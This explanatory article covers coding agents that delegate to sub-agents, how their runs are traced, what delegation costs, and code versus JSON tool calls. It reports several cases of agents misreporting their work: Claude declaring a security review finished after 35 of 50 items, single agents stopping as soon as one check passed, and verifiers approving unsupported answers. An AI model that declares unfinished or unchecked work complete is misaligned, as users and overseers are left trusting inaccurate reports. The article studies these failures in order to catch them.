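# Coding agents that delegate to tool-calling sub-agents, and how their runs can be traced

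## What an orchestrator, a sub-agent and a trace are

A coding agent is a large language model that works on software by reading files, running commands and using the output to decide what to do next. Some coding agents can also start other agents. A central agent, the orchestrator, then divides a task among sub-agents and merges what they return. Programmers use such systems for jobs that span hundreds of files, such as porting a program to another language or searching a codebase for security holes. The orchestrator usually receives only the sub-agents' conclusions, so anyone who wants to check the merged answer needs a record of the whole run, called a trace.

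### The agent loop

A language model turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when ordinary software runs it in a loop. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) shows the mechanism with Ark, a deliberately small coding agent whose loop takes 18 lines of Python. On each pass, the program sends the model the task, the recent history and a request for the next action. The model replies with the name of a tool and an input for it. The program runs the tool, stores the output and begins the next pass. When the model names the action `finish`, the loop ends and the user gets the result. A cap on the number of passes prevents endless runs.

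A tool call is the model's request for the surrounding software to run a tool. Many agents write it in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, such as `{"tool": "read_file", "path": "routes/orders.ts"}`. The model sees the file's contents only after the software runs the call and adds the output, called the tool result, to the model's next input. If the result differs from the file, the model has no other copy of the file to compare it with.

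Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example in which a user asks its model Claude to fix the failing tests in one file. Claude first runs the tests, and three fail. It then reads the source file and the test file. On the third turn it edits the source and runs the tests again, and all three pass. On the fourth turn it replies with only a sentence reporting the fix, and the loop stops because the reply contains no tool call.

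The loop itself does not guarantee that the closing sentence is true. Ark solved eight of ten small maintenance tasks in Valente's test. In one of the two failures, it renamed a function and updated the visible test, but left another module calling the old name. The visible tests passed and the run ended normally; only a hidden test exposed the error.

### The harness, the context window and the trace

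The harness is the software around the model, and it controls which of the model's requests run. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, uses the word for the layer that provides the tools and manages the text the model sees. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also includes sandboxes, permission limits and automatic checks. Ark's harness offers five tools. It works on a temporary copy of the project, rejects any path outside that copy and asks the user before applying a change.

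The harness also selects what the model reads. Models keep nothing between requests, so the harness must resend the relevant history each time. That history has to fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at one time, measured in tokens (fragments of text, often a little shorter than an English word). Claude Code's context window holds the conversation, file contents, command output and the project's standing instructions. As it fills up, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, which can lose detailed instructions from the beginning. Ark uses a cruder rule, sending the four most recent passes in full plus a list of the files read and searches made so far.

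The model's input can therefore leave out much of what has happened in the run. The trace is supposed to record the full sequence of model inputs, outputs, tool calls and results. Ark appends its requests to the model, the replies, any errors, and the user's approval or refusal of the final change to a plain-text log. Anthropic's Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a file on the user's machine. Larger systems often divide the trace into linked, timed entries called spans.

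### When one agent starts another

An orchestrator starts a sub-agent by making a tool call. In Claude Code the tool is called `Agent`, and the orchestrator writes the task as a prompt. The harness opens a new context window, places the task in it and runs a second loop. According to *Subagents in the SDK*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who build on Claude Code, the new window normally also contains the sub-agent's own system prompt (its general instructions), its tool definitions and the project's instruction file. It does not contain the orchestrator's conversation, tool results or system prompt. If the orchestrator has found that one folder uses an unusual login function, the sub-agent starts without that information unless the orchestrator includes it in the task. The exception is a fork, a sub-agent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation.

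The sub-agent passes even less back to the orchestrator. It may read dozens of files, but their contents stay in its own context window, and the orchestrator gets only the final message. This is a large part of the attraction, since the orchestrator's window stays free for the main task. However, the orchestrator then works from a summary, which it may summarise again when it answers the user. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that critical details often disappear after several such handoffs.

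A trace can preserve what the handoff leaves out if it keeps each agent's conversation separate and records how they are linked. Anthropic's software development kit adds a field to every message from inside a sub-agent, identifying the tool call that started that sub-agent. When 40 sub-agents are working at once, a reader needs a link like this to tell which task each file-reading call belongs to.

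### Who holds the plan

Systems with several agents differ in what determines the next step. In the oldest arrangement, a fixed workflow, a programmer chooses the steps in advance, such as listing the files, sending each one to a model and collecting the answers. Anthropic's December 2024 article *Building effective agents* used "workflow" for systems that follow such predefined code paths and "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process. It also described an orchestrator with workers, and recommended it for tasks whose parts nobody can list beforehand, such as a code change where the number of files to edit depends on the task.

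An orchestrator can make these decisions turn by turn, starting a few sub-agents, reading their results and choosing what to do next. Or it can write a script at the beginning that coordinates the sub-agents. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* compares these options by what holds the plan and where intermediate results are stored. The table below takes its two right-hand columns from that comparison and adds the fixed workflow.

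| | Fixed workflow | Orchestrator deciding turn by turn | Orchestrator that writes a script |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Author of the plan | A programmer, before the run | The model, one step at a time | The model, before the script starts |
| What determines the next step | The programmer's code | The model's latest reply | The script |
| Where intermediate results live | Variables in the programmer's code | The orchestrator's context window | Variables in the script |
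| What a user can repeat | The whole program | The definition of a sub-agent | The whole orchestration |
| Typical scale | Whatever the programmer provided for | A few delegated tasks per turn | Dozens to hundreds of agents per run |

The row on intermediate results matters most for tracing. When the orchestrator decides turn by turn, every sub-agent's answer passes through its context window. It can detect an odd answer and rerun the sub-agent, but 40 long answers take up a lot of the window. A script instead stores the answers in variables and passes only its final output to the orchestrator, so an odd intermediate answer goes unnoticed unless the script checks for it or somebody opens the trace.

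The script's advantage is that it loops through every item in a long job. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes how Claude, working through such a job in a single context window, sometimes stops early and declares it finished, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. The sub-agents that the script starts still choose their own tool calls, so the script guarantees that a sub-agent looks at every item, but not that it does so well.

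The pattern developed between 2024 and 2026. In 2024 researchers proposed CodeAct, in which a model acts by writing short programs instead of separate JSON calls. By June 2025 Anthropic had published an account of its research product, in which a lead agent splits a question among sub-agents that search in parallel. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that the account had overcome his scepticism about such systems. Dynamic workflows, the scripts in the right-hand column, followed in late May 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* reports that the programmer Jarred Sumner used them to port Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, to the language Rust. The port was roughly 750,000 lines long and took eleven days from the first commit to the merge.

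### Forty route files and one wrong answer

The running example is an invented web application. Its route files contain the code that runs when a visitor requests one of its addresses. Code that returns private data should first check that the visitor has logged in. Without this check, anyone who finds the address can read the data. The application has 40 route files of about 2,000 tokens each, or about 80,000 tokens in all, and its owner wants to know which routes lack a login check.

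The orchestrator gives each file to one sub-agent. The sub-agent responsible for file 17 calls the file-reading tool, which returns only the beginning of the file without indicating that the rest is missing. Every route in the visible part has a login check, but a route in the missing part does not. The sub-agent reports file 17 as safe. The orchestrator merges this with the other 39 answers and delivers a report that lists file 17 as safe.

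The task is ordinary. The sample script in Anthropic's workflow documentation, for example, audits route files for missing authentication checks with one agent per file. Cut-off results are ordinary too. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) reports in its review of earlier work that long tool results in the context window make models worse at calling tools, so harnesses truncate, mask or compress them. The file-reading tool in LangChain's *READ_FILE_TOOL_DESCRIPTION*, part of a widely used toolkit for building agents, returns up to 100 lines by default. At ten tokens a line, a default read of a 2,000-token file would stop halfway through its 200 lines.

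Well-designed tools make it clear when their output may be incomplete. LangChain's description gives the model the limit in advance and recommends reading large files in sections. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Claude Code's reading tool returns the first page of an over-long file with a notice that the view is partial and directions for reading further. The same reference says that before version 2.1.208, the search tool returned "No files found" when the underlying program rejected a search pattern, even if the text existed. A sub-agent looking for unprotected routes would have had good reason to believe that message.

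The final report doesn't show the mistake about file 17. It has 40 entries for 40 files. If the sub-agent had crashed, there might have been only 39, and anyone who counted them would have noticed. The sub-agent's explanation doesn't reveal the mistake either, because its reasoning is sound for the text it received. It names the routes the sub-agent saw and the login check in each. The orchestrator never opened the file, so it has only this explanation to rely on.

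Having a second model check the answer fails if that model works from the same cut text. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, measured this on a research assistant for a digitised historical archive. One of its tools printed "Searched the FULL text" after scanning at most the first million characters of each text field. Jeffries gave agents real tool results with either this misleading wording or a repaired wording that stated the limits. In the test closest to file 17, where the search term occurred only beyond the cut, agents made unsupported claims in 105 of 105 answers under the misleading wording and in 9 of 105 under the repaired one. Three verifier models then each judged ten false answers that Jeffries had written for the same kind of case. They accepted the answers in all 30 verdicts under the misleading wording and rejected them in all 30 under the repaired one.

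Telling the verifiers to be stricter made no difference. Jeffries had two verifiers judge each of 46 false answers that agents had written. When asked whether an answer was correct, instead of merely supported by the tool output, they still accepted it in 90 of 92 verdicts. Once they also had the missing facts, they accepted none. The experiment covers a single archive, and the repaired wording contained instructions as well as facts, so disclosure alone may not explain all of the agents' improvement. Clear labels also did little to prevent a different error, in which agents presented a document's number as the number of a scanned page. In that case, 94 percent of answers still contained an unsupported claim. The verifier results are still very clear for a silent cut like the one in file 17.

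A full trace of the run includes the sub-agent's call to the reading tool and the shortened text that the tool returned. To find the error, a reader has to open that result, one of at least 40, and compare it with the file on disk. A reader who checks only the progress view for Claude Code's workflows may miss the error, because that view shows only the start of each tool result, and the start of file 17 is intact.

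## Deciding whether to use sub-agents at all

The owner of the 40 route files could have given the whole job to one agent. The files hold about 80,000 tokens, and Willison noted that the research system Anthropic described in June 2025 already had a 200,000-token context window. In published comparisons, systems with sub-agents have usually cost several times as much as a single agent.

### What delegation buys and what it costs

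The main reason to use a sub-agent is to keep irrelevant material out of the main agent's context window. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives the example of a support agent that has to look up a customer's order while diagnosing a technical fault. The lookup adds more than 2,000 tokens of order history, which stay in the window and make the diagnosis worse. A sub-agent can read the history instead and return only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. Anthropic recommends using a sub-agent this way when a subtask produces more than about 1,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the main task.

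Sub-agents can also search in several directions at once. Anthropic presents this mainly as a way to make runs more thorough rather than faster, because the extra computation often makes the whole run longer than a single agent's. Another reason to use sub-agents is to limit permissions. In Anthropic's Claude Code, each sub-agent has its own tool access and permissions, so an orchestrator that is allowed to edit code can send route files to sub-agents that are only allowed to read them.

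Finally, a sub-agent can check finished work. It needs the work and the criteria, but not the history of how another agent produced it, so little is lost in the handoff. When a verifier fails, it is usually because it runs one or two tests, sees them pass and declares success. Anthropic warns that a verifier with no criteria beyond "is this good?" will approve whatever it gets. Jeffries's experiment showed that even a strict verifier needs its own evidence.

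However, in Anthropic's tests, systems with several agents typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. The extra tokens go into duplicated context, messages between agents and summaries for handoffs. In one experiment, Anthropic divided software work among a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, and the sub-agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work. The company now advises dividing a job by the context each part needs. For example, the agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because its context already contains the reasoning behind the code.

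The orchestrator also has to combine the sub-agents' findings. Suppose the sub-agent reading file 5 finds that a shared file applies the login check to a whole folder. The other 39 sub-agents don't get this information unless the orchestrator recognizes that it matters and passes it on.

### The 2025 research system and its token bill

The best-known result in favour of sub-agents comes from Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025). A lead Claude Opus 4 agent with Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent on an internal evaluation of research questions. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system divided the companies among its sub-agents and found the answers, while the single agent searched one company at a time and failed.

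Anthropic also reported that agents used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and systems with several agents about 15 times as many. If the tasks were comparable, a system with several agents used roughly 4 times as many tokens as a single agent.

In the same post, Anthropic analysed scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. The number of tokens used explained 80 percent of the variance in performance by itself, and 95 percent when combined with the number of tool calls and the choice of model. Anthropic thinks multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem.

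If that is right, much of the gain comes from the larger token budget, and dividing the work among sub-agents is one way to use it. A single agent with the same budget might do as well, or it might fill its context window first, in which case sub-agents would still be needed to use more tokens. A correlation can't settle this, because runs that are going well may continue longer and so use more tokens. The 80 percent figure also describes BrowseComp, not the evaluation behind the 90.2 percent. Comparing one agent with several at the same token budget would settle the question.

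Anthropic did not expect the result to carry over to programming because, according to the post, most coding tasks have fewer parts that can truly run in parallel than research does.

### One agent against several on 60 programming tasks

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) made this comparison at equal cost in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, using agents that had to write whole programs. They drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks, ten at each of three difficulty levels. NL2Repo gives the agent a written specification of a Python library. ProgramBench gives it an existing program's documentation and a working copy of that program, called the reference program, which the agent can run but not decompile. Both benchmarks score the new program by the share of hidden tests it passes.

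The agent was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It ran GPT-5.6 Sol and, on ProgramBench, also two newer models. In the single setup, one agent worked alone. In the other, an added sentence allowed the main agent to delegate and decide how. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it delegated in every run, starting a median of 7 to 10 sub-agents. Each run ended when the agent declared the job complete, or after four hours.

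| Benchmark and model | Single agent | With sub-agents | Gain in points | Cost multiple |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 4.7 | 2.6 |

The costs in this table are much more certain than the gains. On NL2Repo, the 95 percent interval for the gain runs from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 8.4, while the interval for the cost multiple runs from 3.26 to 4.46. On ProgramBench, two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, and the gain changed sign between repeats of the comparison on 10 of the 30 tasks. More than half of the 4.7-point gain in the last row comes from one task, on which the single agent scored 13 percent and the system with sub-agents scored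 88 percent. The median gain per task in that row is 1.5 points. Still, the average gain was positive in all four rows.

The advantage of using sub-agents disappears when both systems spend the same amount. On NL2Repo, the single agent had reached 67.1 percent after $3, and the system with sub-agents had reached 31.5 percent. On ProgramBench, also at $3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.6 percent as a single agent and zero with sub-agents, because no test can pass until the program builds. The single agent stayed ahead on ProgramBench at every budget up to about $23, which is more than the $18 average cost of a run with sub-agents.

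When GPT-5.6 Sol delegated to the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, the system scored lower than the single agent on both benchmarks and still cost more. On NL2Repo, the Luna sub-agents accounted for only 3 percent of the cost, but the main agent alone cost 1.6 times as much as a single agent doing the whole job.

A smaller replication used Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 on ten tasks from each benchmark, with one run per setup. On ProgramBench, allowing delegation raised the average score from 90.7 to 95.5 percent at 3.1 times the cost. Opus 5.5 started at most two sub-agents on six of the ten tasks, and on those the two setups scored within 2 points of each other. On three of the four tasks where it delegated more, the setup with sub-agents scored 12.6 to 18.6 points higher. On NL2Repo, the setup with sub-agents scored lower, 90.5 against 94.4, but only because it left out helper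 code that one library's tests needed. Without that library, the two setups were level.

These results only partly address Anthropic's token argument. On ordinary programming tasks, extra spending on sub-agents improved performance little, and a single agent did at least as well on the same budget. Lyu and colleagues also cite a study by Tran and Kiela in which single agents did better on multi-step reasoning questions when thinking tokens were equal. None of this work repeats the test on broad web research, where Anthropic found its large gain.

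### Where the gain on hard tasks comes from

Lyu and colleagues tried to find out why sub-agents did better than a single agent on the hard ProgramBench tasks. The clearest case is atlas, a task to rebuild a tool for managing database schemas. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47 percent of the hidden tests alone and 77 percent with sub-agents. The researchers then gave the single agent one more sentence of instructions, telling it to run every command, option and input format of the reference program before writing any code, record the results, and check each of them before finishing. It then passed 75 percent. A run cost $2.20 with the single agent, $3.80 with the added sentence and $31.00 with sub-agents.

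The sub-agents' work explains why one sentence could replace so many of them. In ten runs on atlas and four other hard tasks, the main agents started 151 sub-agents, none of which wrote any of the final code. The sub-agents ran the reference program and reported what it did. The single agents had skipped much of this checking. The researchers read the ends of 17 single-agent runs, and in every one the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed. On skeema, another database tool, those checks had never connected to a working database.

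The sentence does not help reliably, though. Over 16 hard tasks, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by an average of 6.7 points, while sub-agents raised it by 8.8. The median gains were only 1.3 and 4.9, so a few tasks account for much of the average. The sentence did little for GPT-6 Sol and slightly lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score. When GPT-5.6 Sol ran in a different harness, DeepSeek's dsh, it scored 49.8 percent on atlas without the sentence and 50.3 percent with it. NL2Repo has no reference program, so the researchers instead told the agent to check every example in the specification, and it did worse on all four tasks they tried.

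Newer models may benefit less from sub-agents. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88 percent on atlas without sub-agents, and adding them raised that by only 2 points. Over the 16 hard tasks, the average gain from sub-agents fell from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the gain shrinks as models check their own work more. They cite an earlier study by Kim and colleagues on how agent systems scale, which also found that coordination helped less as the single agent grew stronger.

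The task-level results leave me less sure than that conclusion sounds.

One of the 16 tasks, quinn, pulls the last average down. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97 percent on it working alone and 68 percent with sub-agents, because a module that one sub-agent had added made every client call wait 30 seconds. Without quinn, the average gain still falls, but only from 8.1 points to 4.9. On the ten hard tasks in the random sample, however, the median gain rose from 2.0 points with the oldest of the three models to 8.4 with the newest. The link between task difficulty and gain is also in dispute. Samway and colleagues, whose study Lyu and colleagues discuss, ran their own team of agents on all 200 ProgramBench tasks and found the largest gains on the easy ones.

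The researchers told the agents to keep working on three hard tasks until a time budget ran out, so that early stopping couldn't explain any difference between them. The single agent had up to 20 hours. A long session tends to get stuck. On delta, a program for viewing differences between files, GPT-6.1 Sol made 55 comparisons in one hour, 52 of them on syntax highlighting, and gained no tests. New sessions that started from the same code with an empty conversation looked at many more features and gained 19 and 48 tests in their first hour.

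Every sub-agent starts with an empty conversation, but a single agent can do so too. Lyu and colleagues cleared the agent's context every three hours and let it continue from its own code. This chain of sessions was ahead of the uninterrupted session after the first hour in all six comparisons, but it ended clearly higher in only one, delta with GPT-6.1 Sol. In that comparison, after $153 of spending, two chains had reached 91.7 and 89.3 percent, the system with sub-agents 90.1 percent, and the agent that kept its conversation 82.5 percent.

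With the older GPT-5.6 Sol, fresh sessions did not close the gap on delta. At $260, the system with sub-agents was at 84.0 percent and the single agent at 75.2 percent. The single agent had written all 7,728 lines in one file, while the system with sub-agents had split its code across 22 files. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the modular structure helped, but they did not test this by changing the structure alone.

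Dividing a program also creates gaps between its parts. On lua, an interpreter for a programming language, the main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a sub-agent. Two libraries had to call back into the core for information it did not provide, and no agent was responsible for that connection. The system scored 90.1 percent, compared with 94.5 percent for a single agent that had twice as much time. Most of the tests that only the single agent passed depended on the missing connection.

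### Folding sub-agents back into one loop

Anthropic, which had done much to popularise sub-agents, partly retreated from them in *Building agents* (22 October 2026). The article describes companies that give each team or type of problem its own sub-agent, until the system looks like the company's organisation chart. One customer-facing agent had about a dozen specialists, which made it slow and inconsistent in tone. The article recommends moving many such sub-agents into the main agent's loop.

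The specialists' knowledge then becomes "skills", sets of instructions that the agent loads in full only when it needs them. Until then, it sees only a short description of each. A search function lets it load tool definitions as needed in the same way. One agent therefore no longer has to hold every instruction and tool definition in its context window, which used to be a reason to split the work. In Anthropic's comparisons across several companies, a single agent with skills frequently beat both a system of sub-agents and a single agent with one enormous prompt, often at lower cost. Anthropic's *エージェントの構築* (2026), the Japanese edition, adds that one customer's single-agent loop ran about twice as fast as its earlier system. It also gives the main argument for keeping the work in one agent: an agent that has seen every earlier result can connect them, whereas an orchestrator has only summaries.

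The article still recommends sub-agents when a single agent gets measurably worse as its context window fills up, when several tasks need to run in parallel in fresh windows that the system can then discard, and when one agent keeps choosing the wrong tools or has conflicting instructions. These exceptions cover a good deal of coding work, including large searches through a codebase.

Merging sub-agents can also introduce errors. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German trade report on the article, gives the example of a support agent that became faster after the merger but began answering a question about delivery dates without looking up the shipment. Anthropic therefore suggests starting with about ten test cases with known good answers, merging one sub-agent at a time and checking which cases change. Each case should run several times, because one regression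 appeared in only one of two runs.

This is weaker evidence than the study by Lyu and colleagues, because the customers are anonymous, many of the examples concern customer service, and, as Cornelißen notes, the article also promotes Anthropic's own migration tools. But both support measuring a single agent before adding others. Cornelißen also mentions tests from early October by the evaluation company Vals AI, in which teams of agents cost much more and hardly improved the results.

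### The decision for the 40 route files

Checking route files suits delegation better than writing a program does, because each file is short, the sub-agents only read, and the orchestrator has to merge 40 verdicts instead of 40 pieces of code. The cost multiples above don't transfer directly to this task, as the rough calculation in the table shows. It uses the GPT-5.6 Sol prices that Lyu and colleagues list: $4 per million input tokens, or $0.40 for text that the provider has cached from an earlier request. It assumes that every agent carries 5,000 tokens of fixed instructions and that sub-agents share no cache, and it leaves out the orchestrator and everything the models write.

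| Arrangement | Input tokens over the whole run | Input cost |
| :- | :- | :- |
| One agent, all 40 files requested at once | 90,000 | $0.34 |
| One agent, one file per pass | 1,845,000 | $1.04 |
| Five sub-agents with eight files each, one file per pass | 585,000 | $0.61 |
| Forty sub-agents with one file each | 480,000 | $1.20 |

The single agent that reads one file per pass is expensive because the harness resends the earlier files every time. Forty sub-agents avoid this but pay for the fixed instructions 40 times. At these prices the owner can afford any of the four, so the choice should depend mainly on how many missing login checks each one finds. The owner could decide as follows:

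1. Make a copy of the application and remove the login check from ten routes at known places. Some should be in the last files on the list, and some at the very end of a long file.
2. Run one agent on all 40 files, with an instruction to list every route and quote its login check. Repeat the run a few times, since single runs vary.
3. Look at where the misses fall. If the agent stops early or misses more in the later files, its window is probably the problem. Try a new session for every eight files, then five sub-agents with eight files each.
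4. Before delegating, find out whether any shared file affects the login checks. If one does, include its contents in every sub-agent's task, and give the sub-agents permission only to read.
5. Keep the cheapest arrangement that finds all ten planted errors in every run.

Misses at the ends of long files suggest that the tool silently truncated them, as it did with file 17. This would mislead a single agent as well as a sub-agent, so the owner has to fix the tool instead, or have the agent compare the number of lines it received with the length of the file on disk.

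With 400 files of the same size, the job would take 800,000 tokens, four times a 200,000-token window. The owner would then have to divide it, using either sub-agents or a series of fresh sessions.

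## Choosing between code and JSON for tool calls

Each agent has to tell the harness which tools to run, whether one agent reads the 40 route files or several sub-agents share them. It can send JSON tool calls or write a code action, a program that calls the tools as functions when the harness runs it. The choice changes how much text the model processes. It also determines whether the model reads a tool's results at all, which matters to anyone who later checks the work.

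### Reading the route files both ways

Suppose that each route takes up one line, and that a protected route names the function `requireLogin` on that line. An agent that uses JSON calls gets the list of files and then requests the first one:

```json
{"tool": "read_file", "path": "routes/accounts.ts"}
```

The harness runs the call and adds the file's 2,000 tokens to the conversation. The model reads them, looks for unprotected routes and requests the next file. After the fortieth result, it writes its report.

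A model that writes code can do the same job with one script:

```python
misses = []
for path in await list_files("routes"):
    text = await read_file(path)
    for number, line in enumerate(text.splitlines(), start=1):
        if "router." in line and "requireLogin" not in line:
            misses.append(f"{path}, line {number}: {line.strip()}")
print("\n".join(misses))
```

The script calls the same `read_file` tool 40 times, but it stores each result in the variable `text`, which the next file overwrites. Only what the last line prints enters the model's context. If ten routes lack a login check, the output is ten short lines.

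The table compares the tool results that the model has to process. It leaves out the instructions, the list of files and everything the model writes.

| Method | Tokens of tool results processed |
| :- | :- |
| JSON calls, one file per pass | 1,640,000 |
| JSON calls, all 40 files requested in one turn | 80,000 |
| A script that prints only the misses | A few hundred |

With one file per pass, the model processes no files on the first pass, one on the second and 40 on the last, for a total of 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 40) = 2,000 × 820 = 1,640,000 tokens. Caching lowers the price of the repeated text but not the amount. Without caching, the run that cost $1.04 in the earlier comparison would cost $7.38.

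Most of the saving comes from requesting the files together, which JSON calls also allow. But the model can only do that when it knows all the arguments in advance. If each call needs a value from the previous result, JSON takes one model pass per call, while a script can use each result in the next call without another pass.

### What the script cannot judge

The script only looks for a name on a line. It doesn't test whether `requireLogin` checks anything, and it would accept a route where the name appears only in a comment. It would also wrongly flag every route in a folder that a shared file already protects. The model can sort out these false alarms by opening the flagged files with direct calls. Wrongly accepted routes are harder to catch because nobody reads the lines that the script didn't flag.

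A shortened file is also more dangerous when a script reads it. A model that reads Claude Code's notice about a partial view can request the rest, but this script's loop skips the notice because that line doesn't contain `router.`. The honest wording that helped in Jeffries's experiment only works if a model reads it.

The script can make the check itself, however, and it will do so for every file. Two more lines inside the first loop are enough:

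```python
    if len(text.splitlines()) != await count_lines(path):
        print(f"{path}: incomplete read")
```

This would have caught file 17, provided that `count_lines` works from the file on disk.

OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, the documentation for its version of code actions, similarly recommends a program when code can filter, rank or combine several results into a smaller output, and direct calls when each result should influence the model's next decision. It also recommends direct calls for a final check of citations, unless the program preserves the original output. A security review needs both kinds of work, so the owner might use a script to find candidates and a model to read them.

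### From CodeAct to programmatic tool calling

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen et al., 2024) proposed that models should act by writing programs, an approach it called CodeAct, and included a comparison on 17 models. It argued that models see far more code than tool-call JSON during training. Code also has variables, loops and error messages, whereas designers have to build equivalents into a JSON format.

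"Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents" separately tested two possible advantages of code: models have seen a lot of it in training, and it allows loops and variables. The first test asked for a single tool call, so loops and variables couldn't help. Most models still did at least about as well with code as with JSON or plain text. The second test had 82 tasks that usually needed several tools, and code had the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models. The strongest model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4 percent of the tasks with code, 53.7 percent with text and 52.4 percent with JSON, and it needed about two fewer turns with code. Claude Instant did worse with code, solving 20.7 percent of the tasks compared with 31.7 percent with JSON.

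The gap would probably be smaller today. Each JSON action in this experiment contained only one call, while current models can send many at once. Every run also stopped after ten turns, which penalised formats that needed more turns.

Code actions became more attractive as agents gained access to hundreds of tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic launched in November 2024. Varda and Pai describe in *Code Mode* how the internet company Cloudflare converted MCP tools into a TypeScript programming interface and asked the model to write code that calls it. They found that agents could then handle more tools, and more complicated ones. Cloudflare still labelled the software experimental in mid-2026.

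Anthropic made a similar proposal, with an example in which token use fell from 150,000 to 2,000. The saving in this single example comes from tool definitions rather than tool results. Each tool's definition is in a separate file, and the agent reads only those it needs instead of loading all of them at the start. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a search tool that can achieve much the same with JSON calls by loading definitions on demand. With more than 50 tools connected, it reduces the context used before any work begins from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700.

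Code can pass one tool's result directly to another tool, which a search tool can't do. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that copies a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a customer record. With direct calls, the model reads the transcript as a result and then writes it out as an argument. This could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting, and the model may make mistakes in copying, whereas a script moves the text unchanged.

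In November 2025 Anthropic turned the idea into a feature of its programming interface. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, the current documentation, sets out the steps:

1. The developer uses a field named `allowed_callers` to mark the tools that code may call.
2. Claude writes a Python script, which runs in an isolated container on Anthropic's servers.
3. When the script reaches a tool call, it pauses. The developer's application receives the tool's name and arguments, along with a `caller` field that identifies the script.
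4. The application runs the tool and returns the result to the script, which continues.
5. When the script ends, Claude receives its final output.

Claude doesn't see the intermediate results, but the application handles them all, so it can log them. OpenAI's version works much the same way with JavaScript. It can also call MCP tools from a program, whereas Anthropic's cannot call tools through its MCP connector.

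The savings depend on the task. At launch, Anthropic reported that average token use on complex research tasks fell from 43,588 to 27,297, or 37 percent. In its current documentation, Anthropic reports 38 percent fewer billed input tokens on a project-management test with 75 tools, at the same accuracy. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which each turn needs one or two calls in sequence, scores did not change and cost rose by about 8 percent. A script can't save a pass through the model when the model has to read each result before deciding what to do.

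### Fourteen models with and without code

Anthropic tested only its own models. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared the formats on 14 Anthropic and OpenAI models released between November 2024 and July 2026. It used 309 entries from BFCL v4, a benchmark whose entries each contain a request and a set of functions. A model passes an entry if it makes the expected calls with the expected arguments. The table shows some of the results.

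| Model | Correct with JSON | Correct with code |
| :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73.5% | 84.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9% | 87.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Average of all 14 models | 78.6% | 77.0% |

Code did at least as well as JSON for 11 of the 14 models, but the other three did so badly with it that code's overall average is slightly lower than JSON's. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra gained the most from code, 10.6 points each, but they started from low JSON scores and ended up only 1 to 2 points above what GPT-4o, a much older model, scored with JSON. Their gains may therefore reflect a weakness in their JSON calls as much as the merits of code.

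The three collapses happened because the models wrote a backslash and the letter n where the script needed a real line break, so any script longer than one line failed with a syntax error. Patel and colleagues' conclusion that success with code depends on a model's generation fits the release dates poorly. GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, had the problem, while GPT-5 nano, released in August 2025, didn't.

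How the harness accepts the script may also matter. In the main test, the model had to put its script inside a shell command. A second test used chains of dependent calls, and in the paper's sample run of it, the model passes the script directly to a Python tool. On this test, GPT-4o scored 86.5 percent with code and GPT-5.4 mini scored 80.8 percent, even though chains need scripts of several lines. GPT-4.1 still fell from 98.1 percent with JSON to 40.4 percent with code.

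An earlier study, Hugging Face's *CodeAgents + Structure* (2025), also found that output format affects results. It analysed 15,724 runs of agents that write code. In 2.4 percent of them, the harness couldn't extract a valid program from the model's first reply, and those runs succeeded 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 51.3 percent for the rest. Harder tasks might explain part of that difference. Having the model put its reasoning and code in separate JSON fields raised scores by 2 to 7 points for most capable models, but the small Mistral 7B produced broken code in that format. Since the effect varies by model, it makes sense to test the exact combination of model and output format before relying on it.

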